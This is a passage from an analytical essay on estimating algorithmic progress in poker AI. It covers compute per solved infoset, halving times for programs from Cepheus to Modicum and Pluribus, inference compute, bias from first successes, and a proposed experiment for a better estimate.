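The largest solved game grew 4.5-fold per year on average, but that isn't a rate of algorithmic progress because researchers also used far more computation. The 2007 run took about 1,300 core hours and the 2015 run took 7.9 million, about 6,100 times as many. The 2015 game was 242,000 times larger, so infosets solved per core hour rose only about 40-fold.

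Bowling and colleagues note that, in past experience, a game with a thousand times as many infosets took at least a thousand times as much computation, so dividing game size by core hours is a reasonable way to correct for computation. A 40-fold gain in eight years means the computation needed halved every 18 months, close to the rate for image recognition. Better processors account for some of the gain, though the 2015 solution was also more precise. On a logarithmic scale, about 70 percent of the growth in game size since 2007 came from using more computation.

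The second series holds strength fixed, with Baby Tartanian8 as the target. Its two points are 2 million core hours in 2016 and just under 1,000 for Modicum in 2018, including the core hours spent computing the values at Modicum's stopping points. Two points always lie on a line, so it's impossible to tell from them how steady progress was. Six-player poker has only one point, Pluribus, and so does limit hold'em at Cepheus's level of precision. None of these is enough data to fit a rate with a meaningful margin of error.

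### Does one large drop make a rate meaningless?

The halving time for the second series depends heavily on when the series ends. From 2016 to 2018, it is 2.2 months. DecisionHoldem, a stronger two-player program from 2022, used about four times as much computation as Modicum. If no program had matched Baby Tartanian8 with less computation than Modicum by 2022, extending the series to that year gives a halving time of 6.6 months. The methods are the same in both calculations, but the second includes four years without a new record.

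An average rate can still be useful over a long period. A two-thousandfold drop in compute once a decade averages 2.1-fold per year, which is a fair description of the decade. That rate is almost certainly wrong as a forecast for next year, because the whole drop happens in a single year.

Language models may follow a similar pattern. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. But Grace's curves are smoother, so the size of the jumps probably varies between fields.

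One explanation for poker's jumps is that each came from removing a requirement. CFR removed the need for memory that grew with the square of the number of infosets, and depth-limited search removed the need to search to the end of the hand. This explanation is appealing because a forecaster could list the requirements of today's best method and estimate how much compute or memory each one takes.

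But stopping searches early was not enough to produce the large reduction in computation. DeepStack had already done that, and its preparation still took over a million core hours. The large reduction came only with Modicum, which used less computation to estimate the values of the positions where a search stopped. A forecaster could have seen from DeepStack that early stopping was possible, but not when it would require much less computation. So the evidence supports expecting uneven progress, but doesn't provide a reliable way to predict the next jump.

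### Why no single multiplier exists

Sampling shows most clearly how a saving can grow with the size of a game. Lanctot and colleagues' guarantee for external sampling allows for about 54 times as many iterations, each visiting roughly the square root of the number of nodes. For a game tree with N nodes, the saving is therefore roughly

√N / 54

The formula gives a gain of about 185-fold for 100 million nodes and 18,500-fold for a trillion, but a loss below about 3,000 nodes. The guarantee is cautious, but measurements of other changes show the same reversal. Kim's graphics-processor version of CFR was slower than standard code on small games and much faster on large ones, so anyone who had tested it only on small games would have rejected it. Gundlach and colleagues warn of the same danger for language models, where a developer may have to use a lot of compute before seeing the value of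 a new method.

The gain from a better algorithm depends on the required precision as well as on size. In random games, the advantage of CFR+ over CFR grew as the target became stricter, as the transformer's advantage did in the language-model experiments.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the reference method. The same depth-limited search algorithm saves far more compute over searching to the end of the hand in a six-player game than in a two-player one.

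However, size alone doesn't determine the saving. Lanctot and colleagues tested four games of broadly similar size, and external sampling saved far more in Goofspiel than in latent tic-tac-toe. A function of size would be better than a single multiplier, but it would still require measurements on several kinds of game.

Modicum's savings of 360-fold over Slumbot and 2,900-fold over Baby Tartanian8 both come from the same 700-hour blueprint, so they don't show how savings vary with playing strength. Modicum beat both opponents, but a smaller blueprint might have been enough against Slumbot, so the 360-fold figure could be too low. Measuring how savings vary with strength would require versions of Modicum at several sizes.

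### Computation during use

Estimates of algorithmic progress normally use training compute, and Epoch AI's poker figures are also for training. These figures overstate the total reduction in compute when a program uses more compute during play than the one it is compared with, as Modicum does. When play is included, Modicum's reduction relative to Baby Tartanian8 shrinks to about 87-fold after a million hands and 9-fold after ten million.

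This objection doesn't apply to the most famous comparison, between Pluribus and Libratus, because Pluribus also used less computation during play. For other pairs of systems, the effect can be large in either direction. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models, which generate long chains of text before answering, improved as much as they would have with ten times the training compute, but with much more computation per answer.

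Training compute is the right measure of who can afford to build a program, and total compute is the right measure of who can afford to run it for many users. A single efficiency figure can cover both only if it is given with an assumed amount of use.

### Do first successes cost too much?

A team trying to beat professionals for the first time will use whatever computation it has, because failing is worse than wasting processor time. If a series of systems begins with one built this way, some of the later apparent progress comes only from cutting computation that the original methods never needed.

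If one counts reserved cores, Libratus's idle cores alone account for a factor of two. The stronger evidence is that Modicum's blueprint, made with existing methods and far less computation, came close to Slumbot without search.

If a tenth of Libratus's blueprint computation would have been enough to beat the professionals with 2017 methods, the drop to Pluribus, counting only working cores, would be 24-fold instead of 240-fold, and the halving time would rise from 3.7 to 6.3 months. Nobody has tested whether a tenth would have been enough, so these figures only illustrate how much the estimate could depend on the answer.

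Pluribus was also a first success and probably wasn't tuned to minimize compute, so the biases from the earlier and later systems may partly cancel. The bias is worse when the later system was built specifically to use little compute. The GPT-2 comparison has this problem because it sets a 2019 research model against a program that people have repeatedly modified to train faster.

Excess computation in the first system distorts the estimated yearly gain less when the series is longer. If AlexNet used three times as much computation as its methods required, the yearly gain in image recognition falls from 1.7-fold to 1.5-fold. For two systems only two years apart, an error of the same size can account for most of the estimated gain.

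### How far does poker generalize?

Poker is an unusual source of evidence because its best programs stored a separate entry for every group of situations, so a method that worked with coarser groups reduced computation almost directly. A neural network already shares what it learns between similar situations, and a thousandfold saving from adding search to one should not be expected. But gains that depend on scale and arrive at an uneven pace also appear in research on language models, and the Stratego programs achieved a large saving with neural networks. The poker results are therefore more useful for identifying the kinds of error that a smooth rate of progress can hide than for predicting the size of the next gain.

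Progress on search in no-limit hold'em may also have looked more sudden than it would elsewhere because few teams were behind it. Bowling and colleagues say that dozens of research groups and hobbyists worked on limit hold'em after 2006, but the main advances in no-limit search came from two groups, at Alberta and Carnegie Mellon. With so few publications, many small improvements can appear as one large one. This weakens poker as evidence about the pace of discovery, though it doesn't affect the comparison of finished programs.

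Critics are right that people chose the headline pair, Libratus and Pluribus, for its contrast. Comparing Modicum with Pluribus instead would show computation rising in about a year, because Pluribus solved a harder problem. Neither pair gives a usable rate of algorithmic progress. The 40-fold gain per core hour in limit hold'em is less striking, but it is better to compare with estimates from other fields because it is based on one family of games and a measured level of precision.

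### What a better poker estimate would take

An estimator should choose the target before looking at the programs, then record every year which known method reaches it with the least computation, even in years with no improvement. For a fair comparison, someone should also run the older method at several sizes to find the least computation it needs to reach the target. Publishing the results as a curve, with the reference method named and computation during use listed separately, would let readers calculate the reduction in computation for their own case.

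This would now be affordable for Modicum. One could compute blueprints with 70, 700, 7,000 and 70,000 core hours, then play each against the same fixed opponent with and without search. The four blueprints would take about 78,000 core hours. Playing 250,000 hands with each of the four versions that use search would take another 22,000 at Modicum's original speed. At the cloud prices behind the $144 estimate for Pluribus, the total would be about $1,200, excluding the opponent's computation and the work of rebuilding the program.

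If AIVAT worked as well as in its original tests, each match would have a standard error of about 8 mbb/g. Earlier matches suggest that ten times as much precomputation improves results by roughly 16 to 40 mbb/g, so the experiment could distinguish most of the steps. It would show how much less precomputation a program needs with search to reach each level of strength, which can't be learned by comparing any two famous programs.
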